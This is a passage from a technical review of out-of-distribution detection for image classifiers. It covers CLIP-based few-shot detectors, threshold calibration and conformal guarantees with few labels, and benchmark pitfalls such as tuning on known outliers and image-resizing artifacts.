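Classifying known images and rejecting outliers are overlapping goals, because a detector tends to confuse outliers with ID images that the classifier gets wrong. But methods with similar closed-set accuracy can differ greatly in how well they reject outliers. With 25 labels for each of 50 known CIFAR-100 classes, Kong and colleagues measured a closed-set accuracy of 68.0% for OpenMatch and 67.9% for SSB, but a balanced open-set accuracy of 54.1% for OpenMatch and 62.5% for SSB. FixMatch, which rejects nothing, had a higher closed-set accuracy than either, at 69.9%.

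Improving one goal can also hurt the other. Fan and colleagues found that training the classifier on confident outliers improved its accuracy but made detection worse when the classifier and the detector shared all their features. In SemiHOC, a higher learning rate or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made predictions more cautious, which improved the placement of outliers but worsened that of ID images.

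A detector that selects training images should usually be more lenient than one that screens inputs to the finished classifier, even if both use the same score, because the same mistake does different harm at each stage. During training, accepting a fox as a dog may do little harm and can even add useful variety, but rejecting most of the unusual dogs leaves the classifier with too little to learn from. When the classifier is used in a clinic, accepting an unfamiliar disease can mean a wrong diagnosis, while rejecting a familiar one usually means that a doctor has to look at it.

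The choice of the final model matters for the same reason. The comparisons in *IOMatch*, *Diversify and Conquer*, and Chen and colleagues' paper all use the model from the epoch with the best closed-set accuracy and measure its open-set accuracy. A model from another epoch might reject outliers better, but finding it would require labelled outliers.

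## Few labels with a pretrained vision-language model

Methods that learn from a mixed pool still need a few labelled images to show what the known classes look like. A model trained to match images with words can start from the class names alone.

### Comparing an image with class names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn an image and a sentence into feature vectors of the same length. The two encoders were trained together on 400 million captioned images, using a contrastive loss that matches each image with its caption. To classify an image, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image vector. The sentence vectors serve as class centres, so a shortage of labelled images does not make the centres less accurate.

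Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, built a detector on this, called maximum concept matching (MCM). If $s_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the sentence for class $k$, the score is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}},\qquad \tau=1.$$

The similarities usually differ by only a few hundredths, so the score is close to

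$$\frac1K\big(1+s_{\max}(x)-\bar s(x)\big),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity over all classes. MCM therefore ranks images by how far the best class is ahead of the average, much as ODIN does at a high temperature.

Take an unusual photograph of a dog and a photograph of a fox, with three known classes.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Horse | Largest similarity | Lead over the average | MCM score |
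|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Fox | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.027 | 0.342 |

MCM gives the fox a lower in-distribution (ID) score than the dog, even though the fox's largest similarity is higher. The fox is fairly similar to every sentence, so its largest similarity exceeds the others by less. The scores are close to 1/3 because there are three classes. With 100 classes they are close to 0.01, so each list of classes needs its own threshold.

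With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes, applying a softmax to CLIP's similarities lowered the average FPR95 on four sets of far outliers from 69.1% to 42.7%. In ordinary classifiers, however, the energy score usually beats the softmax. Ming and colleagues explain that ordinary training already drives the logits far apart, so a softmax makes overconfidence worse, whereas CLIP's similarities are nearly equal and need to be spread out.

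They also prove that the softmax cannot increase the share of outliers accepted if the temperature is above a certain bound and outliers are about equally similar to most classes. From their plots for 100 ImageNet classes, they estimate the bound at 0.65, well below the temperature of 1 that they use. But this estimate is fragile, because lowering the assumed threshold from 0.011 to 0.0105 would raise the bound to about 1.25, above the temperature they use.

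MCM averaged 90.8% AUROC on the four outlier sets. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features with all the ImageNet labels reached 92.3% with the energy score, so more than a million labels added only 1.5 points. The Mahalanobis score, with class centres computed from CLIP's image features instead of text, reached 73.1%.

### Tuning the prompt on a few images

A few labelled images can adapt CLIP to a task. CoOp, a method from 2022, replaces the words "a photo of a" with $N$ vectors $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_N$ that all classes share, and leaves both encoders unchanged. If $g$ is the text encoder and $c_k$ the name of class $k$, the similarity becomes

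$$s_k(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\,g(\omega_1,\dots,\omega_N,c_k)\big),$$

and training adjusts the vectors to minimise the usual classification loss

$$L_{\text{CoOp}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_y(x)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}.$$

Anything that helps the right class win on the training images lowers the loss, including the background, as Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *LoCoOp*. If most of the labelled dogs stand on grass, the features of the dog sentence can move towards grass, which improves the classification of other dogs on grass. But if the move adds 0.04 to the dog similarity of any image with grass in it, and the fox in the example stands on grass, the fox's MCM score rises from 0.342 to 0.351. That is close to the 0.352 of the dog, which was photographed indoors.

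Ming and colleagues tested a related case with photographs in which each type of bird usually appeared against a particular background. The outliers had the same backgrounds but showed other things, such as boats. A classifier fine-tuned from CLIP on the labelled birds accepted 39.6% of the outliers, while MCM without fine-tuning accepted 5.9%.

The loss and the score also emphasise different classes. CLIP classifies with a temperature of about 0.01, so a class whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.03 higher than another's is 20 times as probable. Training therefore concentrates on the incorrect classes most similar to the image, while MCM at a temperature of 1 gives every class nearly equal weight.

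In Zeng, Cheng and colleagues' *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025), CoOp raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 68.6% with one label per class and to 71.4% with 16. But its average AUROC on the four far outlier sets was 89.7%, below untuned CLIP's 90.7%. AUROC fell from 94.2% to 88.8% on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist but rose from 85.8% to 88.4% on textures. CoOp also made confidence a much better indicator of the classifier's mistakes on ID images. AUROC for that task rose from 69.7% to 81.6% with one label per class, so a few labels can improve confidence on known classes without making it more useful for detecting outliers.

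### Background regions as outliers

LoCoOp, Miyai and colleagues' method, turns the background into training outliers. CLIP's image encoder also produces features for each of 196 regions of an image, and these can be compared with the class sentences too. Let $p_i$ be the class probabilities for region $i$. If the image's true class is not among the 200 most probable of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for that region, LoCoOp treats the region as irrelevant to the class. For these regions, $J$, it adds a term that rewards high entropy $H$, meaning evenly spread probabilities:

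$$L_{\text{LoCoOp}}=L_{\text{CoOp}}-0.25\;\text{mean}_{j\in J}\,H(p_j).$$

A patch of grass behind a dog should then be no more similar to the dog sentence than to any other. The method needs no outlier images and takes only about 1.4 times as long to train as CoOp.

LoCoOp works best with a score called GL-MCM, which adds the largest class probability in any single region to the MCM score. With 16 labels per class, this combination reached an average AUROC of 93.5% and an FPR95 of 28.7%, compared with 91.8% and 30.7% for CoOp with the same score. LoCoOp's classification accuracy was slightly lower than CoOp's, at 71.7% against 72.1%, possibly because backgrounds such as grass help to identify objects such as dogs.

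With one label per class, LoCoOp's FPR95 was 33.5%, compared with 42.8% for MCM. GL-MCM achieved most of this improvement without any training, reaching 35.5%. On iNaturalist, one-shot training worsened FPR95 from 15.2% to 24.6%.

Background regions are also poor stand-ins for near outliers, because learning that grass is not a dog does little to separate foxes from dogs. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared LoCoOp with untuned MCM on harder tests. With ten known ImageNet classes and 20 similar ones as outliers, such as wolves when dogs are known, LoCoOp's AUROC was 92.8% and MCM's was 98.9%. With all 1,000 classes known and outliers from NINCO, a set of near outliers, LoCoOp's was 69.2% and MCM's was 74.1%.

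### Supplying outlier names and images

Since CLIP understands text, a detector can learn from the names of outlier classes without having pictures of them. Fang, Easwaran and Genest (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection*, use 50 prompts with fixed names taken from other datasets and 50 whose names are themselves learnable vectors. If $t_y$ is the prompt for the image's true class and $O$ the set of outlier prompts, the main loss has the form

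$$-\log\frac{a\,e^{\cos(x,t_y)/\sigma}}{a\,e^{\cos(x,t_y)/\sigma}+(1-a)\sum_{o\in O}e^{\cos(x,t_o)/\sigma}},$$

where $a$ balances the two kinds of prompt and $\sigma$ is a temperature. Further losses keep images closer to the ID prompts than to the average outlier prompt, and keep the learnable outlier prompts near the fixed ones. The method, AMCN, also sets a separate threshold for each class, because some classes are more varied than others.

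On the four far outlier sets with ImageNet as the ID data, AMCN reached an average AUROC of 92.5% with one shot and 94.3% with eight. SCT, another prompt-tuning method, reached 92.0% and 93.5%. Removing AMCN's fixed outlier names lowered its eight-shot AUROC on textures from 93.4% to 88.4%. Performance elsewhere depends on how closely the chosen names match the actual outliers.

The class thresholds are harder to assess because the code must differ from the published formulas. Each threshold combines the mean and standard deviation of the scores of that class's training images, but the formula for the standard deviation divides by the number of images minus one, which is zero with one shot. The published rule also rejects an image when its class score is above the threshold, even though that score rises with the class's logit.

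Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generate outlier images instead. Their method, SynOOD, works in four steps:

1. A multimodal language model lists what an ID image contains apart from its main object. For a panda, this might be bamboo, leaves and a railing.
2. An image generator redraws the picture from that list, so that the background takes over and the panda gradually disappears.
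3. A ResNet-50 computes the energy score of the new image, and the gradient of a loss adjusts the generator's starting noise. This happens three times per image.
4. CLIP matches each new image to one of about 11,000 names of things outside the known classes. Training then strengthens these matches by adjusting a layer added to the image encoder and, separately, the features of about half the names.

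The published loss in the third step is a constant minus the energy score. Lowering it raises the energy score, so the image continues to look ID to the ResNet while its content changes. This is how the method gets outliers close to the boundary. The final score compares an image's total similarity to the known names with its total similarity to all names:

$$S(x)=\frac{\text{sim}(x,\text{known})}{\text{sim}(x,\text{known})+\text{sim}(x,\text{outlier names})}.$$

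SynOOD reached an AUROC of 97.0% and an FPR95 of 14.3% on the four far outlier sets. NegLabel, which uses the same kind of score without training, reached 94.2% and 25.4%. Most of the improvement came from how SynOOD makes its images, since images generated directly from the outlier names lowered FPR95 only to 21.9%.

However, this is not really a few-shot result, because SynOOD used 50,000 ImageNet images, about 50 per class, and a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet to guide the generator. A clinic with a few labelled images of each disease would have no such classifier.

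### Staying close to the original CLIP

If tuning on a few images damages what CLIP already knows, another remedy is to limit how far the tuned model can move. GOOD, Li, Cao and colleagues' method, adds a penalty to LoCoOp for departing from the original outputs. Let $f_k$ be the tuned model's output for class $k$, $f_k^0$ the original's, and $u$ the original's confidence in its top class. The loss is the average over training images of

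$$(1-u)\,L_{\text{LoCoOp}}+0.3\,u\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|f_k-f_k^0\big|.$$

When CLIP is 90% confident about an image, the few-shot loss has a weight of 0.1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.27. At 20% confidence, the weights are 0.8 and 0.06. Training therefore changes CLIP mainly on images where its confidence was low.

A theorem bounds the tuned model's error by a sum that includes its training loss and its distance from a reference model. The bound holds for any reference model, even a poor one, so the evidence for choosing CLIP comes from the experiments.

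With one shot and the GL-MCM score, GOOD lowered the average FPR95 on the far outlier sets from LoCoOp's 34.6% to 31.2%. The paper also reports that AUROC rose from 91.1% to 92.0%, but LoCoOp's four results average 92.1%, so AUROC did not improve. Most of the improvement in FPR95 came from iNaturalist, where it fell from 28.2% to 15.9%, close to what GL-MCM achieves without training. On three harder outlier sets with ImageNet as the ID data, GOOD's AUROC equalled untuned MCM's to two decimal places, so the penalty prevented damage but the labels did not improve detection. The penalty also reduced the benefit for classification, with 16-shot accuracy at 70.3% compared with 71.4% for LoCoOp.

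Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, keep the original model and use it alongside the tuned one. Let $z_0$ and $t_0$ be CLIP's original image and text features, and $z_a$ and $t_a$ the adapted ones, all of length 1. Their method, MM-Log, adds up the four possible similarities:

$$S_k=(z_0+z_a)^\top(t_{0,k}+t_{a,k})=z_0^\top t_{0,k}+z_0^\top t_{a,k}+z_a^\top t_{0,k}+z_a^\top t_{a,k}.$$

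Training applies the usual classification loss to this sum, and the detector computes an energy score from it. An outlier may match the adapted features through a shortcut such as grass, but the sum is meant to give it a high score only if it also matches the original features.

The mathematical guarantee for this idea is very weak. If adaptation turns an image's or a sentence's features by an angle $\delta$, the sum cannot exceed $4\cos(\delta/2)$. If every image feature is within an angle $\varepsilon$ of every text feature for the right class, the sum is at least $4\cos\varepsilon$. These bounds separate outliers from ID images only if $\delta>2\varepsilon$. A typical CLIP similarity of 0.26 corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Training cannot change the angle between the original image and text features, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least that large. The outlier's features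 would then have to turn by more than 150 degrees, almost reversing their direction.

MM-Log reached an AUROC of 95.7% and an FPR95 of 18.5% on the far outlier sets. On three near outlier sets, its AUROC was 89.1% and its FPR95 41.3%, compared with 82.2% and 58.8% for the original features alone. Training used only in-distribution images, but the main results tables do not give the number of shots.

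Comparing different combinations of the four similarities shows where the improvement comes from.

| Similarities used | AUROC, far outliers | FPR95, far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Original image and text only | 90.7 | 42.6 |
| Adapted image and text only | 89.7 | 45.9 |
| Both of these | 90.0 | 46.6 |
| Adapted text with adapted and original image | 94.6 | 21.4 |
| All four | 95.7 | 18.5 |

Combining the original model's image-text similarities with the adapted model's did not help. Most of the gain came from comparing the adapted text features with both the original and adapted image features, and including the original text features added about one point.

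The next table collects results from different papers on the four far outlier sets, so the figures are only roughly comparable. For instance, Tamang and colleagues list LoCoOp at 91.6%, about two points below its published 16-shot result.

| Method | Labelled images per class | Additional resources | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | – | 90.8 | 42.7 |
| CoOp, MCM score | 16 | – | 91.9 | 36.8 |
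| LoCoOp, GL-MCM score | 16 | – | 93.5 | 28.7 |
| GOOD, GL-MCM score | 16 | – | 92.9 | 28.8 |
| AMCN | 8 | 50 outlier names | 94.3 | 30.6 |
| MM-Log | Not given | – | 95.7 | 18.5 |
| SynOOD | About 50 | ImageNet classifier, image generator, 11,000 outlier names | 97.0 | 14.3 |

### Do more labels improve detection?

Tamang and colleagues trained MM-Log with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 images per class, using two versions of CLIP. Classification accuracy rose steadily with the number of images, but detection of far outliers was best at 1 and 16 images per class. They attribute the uneven detection results to a conflict between fitting the known classes and preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining.

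That conflict could explain a steady decline, but not why detection recovers at 16 shots and worsens again at 32. The second peak could plausibly be due to chance. Each result is an average over three runs, and in the main experiments the standard deviation between runs was 0.8 points for AUROC and 4.0 for FPR95.

Other methods show a different pattern. The table gives the average AUROC on the same four outlier sets. ID-Like uses random crops of ID images as outliers, and its results come from the GOOD paper.

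| Method | 0 shots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, MCM score | 90.8 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
| LoCoOp, GL-MCM score | 90.8 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| AMCN | – | 92.5 | – | – | 94.3 | – |
| GOOD, GL-MCM score | – | 92.0 | – | – | – | 92.9 |
| ID-Like | – | 91.7 | – | – | – | 91.0 |

Every increase in shots improved AUROC for CoOp and LoCoOp, although CoOp was worse than no training until it had four images per class. The GOOD paper's 16-shot figures for CoOp are identical to Miyai and colleagues' four-shot figures, so they leave out part of CoOp's improvement. ID-Like's AUROC fell slightly because a gain on textures did not make up for losses on the other three sets. On medical images, LoCoOp's results hardly changed with the number of training images.

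The peaks at one and 16 shots therefore look specific to MM-Log. It adapts the image features as well as the prompt, which gives it more ways to overfit. The broader finding, that accuracy and detection need not improve together, has better support. ID-Like and Zeng and colleagues' results for CoOp are consistent with it, and LoCoOp improves detection but loses a little accuracy.

All the ImageNet curves are averages over far outliers, so they don't show whether more labels help with near ones. That question matters more in practice, because LoCoOp did worse than untuned CLIP on near outliers.

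### Does pretraining remove the label problem?

A pretrained vision-language model can largely replace task-specific labels for everyday objects and far outliers. MCM, which uses no labels, came within 1.5 points of a classifier trained on CLIP's features with every ImageNet label, and LoCoOp exceeded that classifier's AUROC with 16 labels per class. CLIP still needed labelling, in the form of the 400 million captions it learned from, but users no longer have to label data for each new task.

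The advantage shrinks as the list of known classes grows. On the same four outlier sets, MCM's AUROC was 99.8% with ten known ImageNet classes, 94.5% with 100 and 90.8% with 1,000. An outlier is more likely to resemble one of 1,000 classes than one of ten. This may also explain why MCM separated dogs from wolves so well with ten known classes but accepted 79% of NINCO's near outliers with all 1,000.

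Near outliers remain difficult even for the strongest methods. MM-Log accepted 59% of the NINCO images, and SynOOD accepted 72% of near outliers in the OpenOOD benchmark. SynOOD's AUROC on those OpenOOD outliers was 77.6%, while four detectors trained on all of ImageNet, with over a million labelled images, scored between 79.0% and 82.2%. Abundant labels therefore still seem to help in detecting near outliers.

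Specialised images are a harder test. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP-like models trained on medical images and text. Each task had two known classes. For eye photographs, these were normal eyes and diabetic retinopathy, with glaucoma and macular degeneration as outliers. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unknown diseases. The fuller descriptions add details such as diagnostic criteria and lesion appearance to the class names.

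| Images | MCM, class names | MCM, fuller descriptions | LoCoOp, 50-shot | LoCoOp, 50-shot, fuller descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 53.9 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| Chest scans | 53.7 | 71.1 | 74.5 | 77.9 |
| Tissue slides | 55.9 | 63.0 | 55.6 | 69.5 |

With class names alone, detection was barely better than chance, even though the eye model separated the two known classes with an AUROC of 94.3%. Having only two classes may be part of the problem. MCM's score then depends only on the difference between the two similarities, so an eye with glaucoma can score highly just because it looks much less like a normal eye than like a diabetic one.

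The fuller descriptions raised AUROC by 7 to 17 points without any training images. A short name such as "pneumonia" gives the model little information about what a scan should show, so better descriptions can make up for some of the missing labels. Fifty labelled images per class also helped, except on tissue slides when LoCoOp used only the class names. But even the best result, 77.9%, is well below what these methods achieve on everyday photographs.

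Better descriptions can also make some OOD images harder to detect. With one level of added description, the model for chest scans had an AUROC of 13% against ImageNet photographs, so it usually rated a photograph as more ID than a scan. Ju and colleagues observe that some medical models confidently put nearly all natural images into a single class.

CLIP's pretraining data, like that of image-only encoders, probably included many of the classes treated as "unknown" in these tests. Ming and colleagues define outliers by the classes of the current task, so a fox can count as one even if CLIP was pretrained on many captioned images of foxes. This is a fair test if the detector's future outliers will also be things covered in pretraining, but it may greatly overstate performance on things that are new to the model, such as a product launched after pretraining.

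Methods that use outlier names probably depend even more on this exposure, because a name helps only if CLIP has learned what the named thing looks like. The weak medical results are consistent with this, but they could also be due to the outliers being close to the known classes or to the use of different models. A direct test would be to pretrain two copies of a model, leaving images and captions of certain classes out of one copy's training data, and compare how well each detects those classes as outliers.

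## Setting thresholds and testing detectors with few labels

A pretrained model can score an image without labelled examples, but setting a threshold meant to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs requires a sample of inputs known to be ID. When labels are scarce, that sample is small, and the images in it are unavailable for training.

### How far a threshold can miss

Suppose an engineer holds out $n$ labelled images, scores them and sets the threshold at the lowest score, so that the detector accepts all of them. The share $A$ of new ID inputs that it will accept depends on which images the engineer happened to pick. Let $t_a$ be the threshold that accepts exactly a share $a$ of ID inputs. The engineer's threshold accepts less than that only if all $n$ scores lie above $t_a$. Each does so with probability $a$, and therefore

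$$P(A<a)=a^n.$$

This is the Beta($n$, 1) distribution, with mean $n/(n+1)$. It applies to any detector, good or bad, as long as ties are rare and the held-out images are a random sample of the ID data that the detector will be used on.

With 25 held-out images, the detector accepts 96.2% of new ID inputs on average, with a 5% chance of accepting fewer than 88.7%. With four images, the average is 80%, with a 5% chance of accepting fewer than 47%. The CIFAR-100 tests of STEP and TSL use four labels per class in total. A detector like AMCN, which has a separate threshold for each class, could therefore accept nearly all of one class and less than half of another, even if both were equally easy to recognise.

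With more images, the engineer can set the threshold at the $l$-th lowest score. The share of new ID inputs rejected then follows a Beta($l$, $n+1-l$) distribution. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) applied this known result to outlier detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. The table uses the largest $l$ for which the average share rejected is at most 5%. No such $l$ exists for four images, so that row uses the lowest score.

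| Held-out ID images | Threshold | ID inputs accepted, average | 5% chance of accepting fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lowest score | 80.0% | 47.3% |
| 25 | Lowest | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| 50 | 2nd lowest | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 250 | 12th lowest | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 95.0% | 93.8% |

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on photographs of house numbers. They drew 53 separate sets of 10,000 images, used each set to choose a threshold meant to reject 10% of ID images, and measured the actual rejection rate on more than 520,000 other images. The rates varied as predicted. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points for sets of 10,000 images, compared with 3.7 points when the threshold is the lowest of 25 scores.

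AUROC cannot reveal this problem because it depends only on the ranking of inputs. FPR95 does not reveal it either, because researchers normally set its threshold on the ID test images themselves. He et al. had 9,000 of those images, far more than the number of labels they had.

When few images are held out to set the threshold, the share of outliers accepted can depend heavily on which images those are. Suppose that ID and outlier scores follow bell curves of equal width with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 96% and the FPR95 about 20%. If the threshold is the lowest of 25 held-out ID scores, the share of outliers accepted has a 90% chance of lying between 10% and 64%.

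### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal methods use held-out examples, called the calibration set, to control how often a detector rejects ID inputs. They give each new input $x$ a p-value, based on how many of the $n$ calibration images look at least as unusual:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:S(x_i)\le S(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If the detector rejects every input with $p(x)\le 5\%$, it rejects at most 5% of ID inputs on average. This holds for any score and any sample size, but it is not useful with very few images, because the smallest possible p-value with $n$ images is $1/(n+1)$. With four images that is 20%, so the detector never rejects anything. It needs at least 19 images to reject any input at the 5% threshold.

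The average covers all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that this guarantees nothing about the particular set in use, and gives a minimum calibration size for a guarantee that holds with high probability. If the threshold is the lowest calibration score, the engineer needs $0.95^n\le 0.05$, or at least 59 images, to be 95% sure of accepting at least 95% of ID inputs. Novello and colleagues describe stricter p-values that hold for every threshold at once with a chosen probability. These make the detector reject less often, so it also accepts more outliers.

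*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which is four times the size of the entire labelled set in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

Holding out even 59 of those 250 labels makes the detector worse. In the Gaussian example with 128 features, the estimated inverse covariance would be 3.5 times too large on average instead of 2.2 times. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, holding out 59 would leave about 3.4 per class. Setting the threshold on the same images used to estimate the covariance would avoid holding any out, but that threshold can reject nearly every new ID input. A compromise is to divide the labelled images into five parts and score each part with a detector fitted to the other four. Every labelled image is then used for both fitting and setting the threshold, but the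 scores come from five slightly different detectors, so the Beta formula no longer holds exactly.

Setting the threshold on the unlabelled pool is unreliable because the pool may contain outliers. If one pool image in six is an outlier and the threshold accepts 95% of the pool, the detector accepts at least 70% of the outliers, because it rejects only 5% of the pool.

If a score depends on the calibration set, the size of that set can also affect which score is best. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) compared two such scores for detecting shifted data. One counts the classes that remain plausible at a single confidence level, and the other, TV-MMI, is more detailed. The count was slightly better with 100 calibration examples, but TV-MMI was consistently better with 500 or more.

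Conformal guarantees don't cover outliers, so a detector that scores inputs at random can satisfy one while accepting 95% of outliers. The guarantee also fails if the calibration images differ from later ID inputs. Benchmarks usually label the same number of images from each class, but a skin clinic sees some conditions far more often than others. If the common conditions get low scores, the clinic will reject more patients' images than the calibration set suggested.

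### Tuning on known outliers

Many detectors have settings besides the threshold, and researchers often use known outliers to choose them. For example, Zhou and colleagues tested UOOD in two ways, choosing the final model with known outliers in one and by its training loss in the other.

Using known outliers raised AUROC from 80.87% to 97.81% on CIFAR-10 and downsampled LSUN images, and by an average of 6.2 points over all eight pairs of datasets. The supplement to *STEP* suggests why: as UOOD trained, its loss fell but its AUROC swung widely from epoch to epoch, so the loss was a poor guide to the best model.

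A single run can also score far below the 80.87% average. The standard deviation over five runs was 24 points, which would fit four runs at about 92% and one at about 37%. Someone without known outliers would not know whether their run had gone well or badly.

Tuning works less well when the test outliers differ from those used for tuning. Zhou and colleagues trained and tuned detectors with shrunken Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, then tested them on four other outlier sets. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known classes.

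| Test outliers | Mahalanobis | UOOD | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunken (known) | 75.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| LSUN, shrunken | 81.1 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| iSUN, shrunken | 74.4 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, patches | 55.7 | 69.8 | 93.2 |
| LSUN, patches | 17.7 | 57.2 | 91.7 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that tuned methods fluctuate greatly on unknown outliers. Neither tuned method lost much on shrunken pictures of new scenes, but both did far worse on patches, even patches from the same Tiny ImageNet classes. The Mahalanobis score got 17.7% on LSUN patches, which means it usually rated a patch as more ID than a real CIFAR-10 image. The tuned settings seem to have suited the way the outlier images were processed more than the unknown classes they showed. The size of the Mahalanobis score's drop is uncertain, because the main results in *STEP* give it 86.9% on the first row's outliers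 instead of 75.2%.

The same problem occurs when labels are plentiful. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) used all the CIFAR-100 labels, tuning detectors on one outlier set and testing them on others. On shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures, the Mahalanobis score reached 97.8% when tuned on the same kind of outlier, but averaged 87.7% across different tuning sets, with a standard deviation of 16 points. No tuning set was best for every kind of outlier. Tuning on shrunken scenes worked well for detecting Tiny ImageNet, while tuning on handwritten digits worked better for detecting pictures of clothing.

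Tuning a detector separately for each outlier set in effect tests several detectors as if they were one. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) partly avoids this by pooling five outlier sets into one test, so a single threshold has to work for all of them. This is closer to real use, where nobody knows in advance what kind of outlier will appear.

### Test outliers in the training pool

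The main tests of STEP and TSL use the same outliers in the unlabelled pool and the test set. This practice goes back to the original paper on UOOD, Yu and Aizawa's *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019). They held out 1,000 images for tuning and used the remaining test images, ID and outlier, for both unsupervised training and evaluation.

This is a reasonable test for sorting a fixed collection, such as a hospital's archive of scans, but a poor guide to how a detector will handle new patients. Further tests by He and colleagues show how much the overlap matters. The table gives FPR95 on shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures with CIFAR-100 as the known classes.

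| Outliers in the pool | STEP | TSL |
|---|---|---|
| The test images themselves | 13.5 | 4.3 |
| Other shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures | 17.0 | 7.6 |
| Patches of Tiny ImageNet pictures | 72.3 | 57.5 |

Reusing the same images improved the results only slightly. The difference was even smaller when animals were the known classes and vehicles the outliers, with TSL's FPR95 at 24.0% on the pool itself and 24.9% on new images. Having outliers in the pool that look like the test outliers mattered far more. Part of the jump in the last row may occur because a small patch often does not show the object that defines its class, but how the images were processed is another likely cause.

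### Black frames and jagged edges

Zhou and colleagues state that they took their outlier images from the files Liang and colleagues released with ODIN. Those files have two defects, one in the patches and one in the shrunken images.

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* reports that every patch has a black frame two pixels wide. The frame is probably a mistake, since it makes the files 36 by 36 pixels instead of 32 by 32. Removing it lowered ODIN's AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 2 to 7 points, but raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC in seven of them.

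A frame that appears on every outlier could help STEP a great deal. STEP's features include the output of the network's first layer, which responds to simple patterns such as edges, so the frame would make the outliers close neighbours of one another. This may explain why STEP reached an AUROC of 99.99% on the patches but only about 91% on vehicles against animals, where all the images come from CIFAR-10. However, nobody appears to have tested STEP on patches without frames, and its code may have cut the frames off before training.

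The defect in the shrunken pictures is the faulty resizing that Tack and colleagues found. They showed how revealing its traces are with a score that uses no neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$\text{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2,$$

and treats an image as an outlier if its total is far from the average for ID images. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, this score had an AUROC of 95.7% on the shrunken LSUN pictures and 90.5% on those from Tiny ImageNet. On versions that Tack and colleagues resized correctly, it fell to 44.1% and 52.8%, which is no better than guessing.

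A roughness score beat the tuned Mahalanobis score in Zhou and colleagues' main experiment by about 5 and 4 points on the same two sets. It needs hardly any labels, because 250 images are enough to estimate one average. STEP beat the roughness score by 3 and 5 points, and those margins are a fairer measure of what STEP adds than its distance from 50%.

*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) found much the same with a simple statistical model of pixel colours. Its average precision was 99.0% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures and 99.8% on shrunken LSUN pictures, where guessing would give about 50% because there were equal numbers of ID images and outliers. When the outliers were a CIFAR-10 class left out of training, its average precision was 11.2%, little better than the 10% or so expected from guessing. An ordinary classifier's softmax score reached 34.9% on that harder task, so the outliers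 could be detected to some degree without relying on pixel colours alone.

The resizing method can matter more than the choice of detector. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) shrank the same 10,000 LSUN pictures in four ways. Nearest-neighbour resizing, the crudest of these, keeps some pixels and discards the rest, leaving jagged edges. The table gives FPR95 for detectors trained with all the labels. The Gram-matrix detector flags inputs with unusual correlations between features.

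| Known classes | Detector | Nearest-neighbour resizing | Bilinear resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax score | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy score | 28.6 | 34.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrix | 1.8 | 46.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy score | 52.4 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrix | 38.7 | 78.1 |

The Gram-matrix detector looks almost perfect on CIFAR-10 and the energy score looks mediocre when images are resized with the nearest-neighbour method. The energy score does better than the Gram-matrix detector if the resizing is bilinear, which blends neighbouring pixels.

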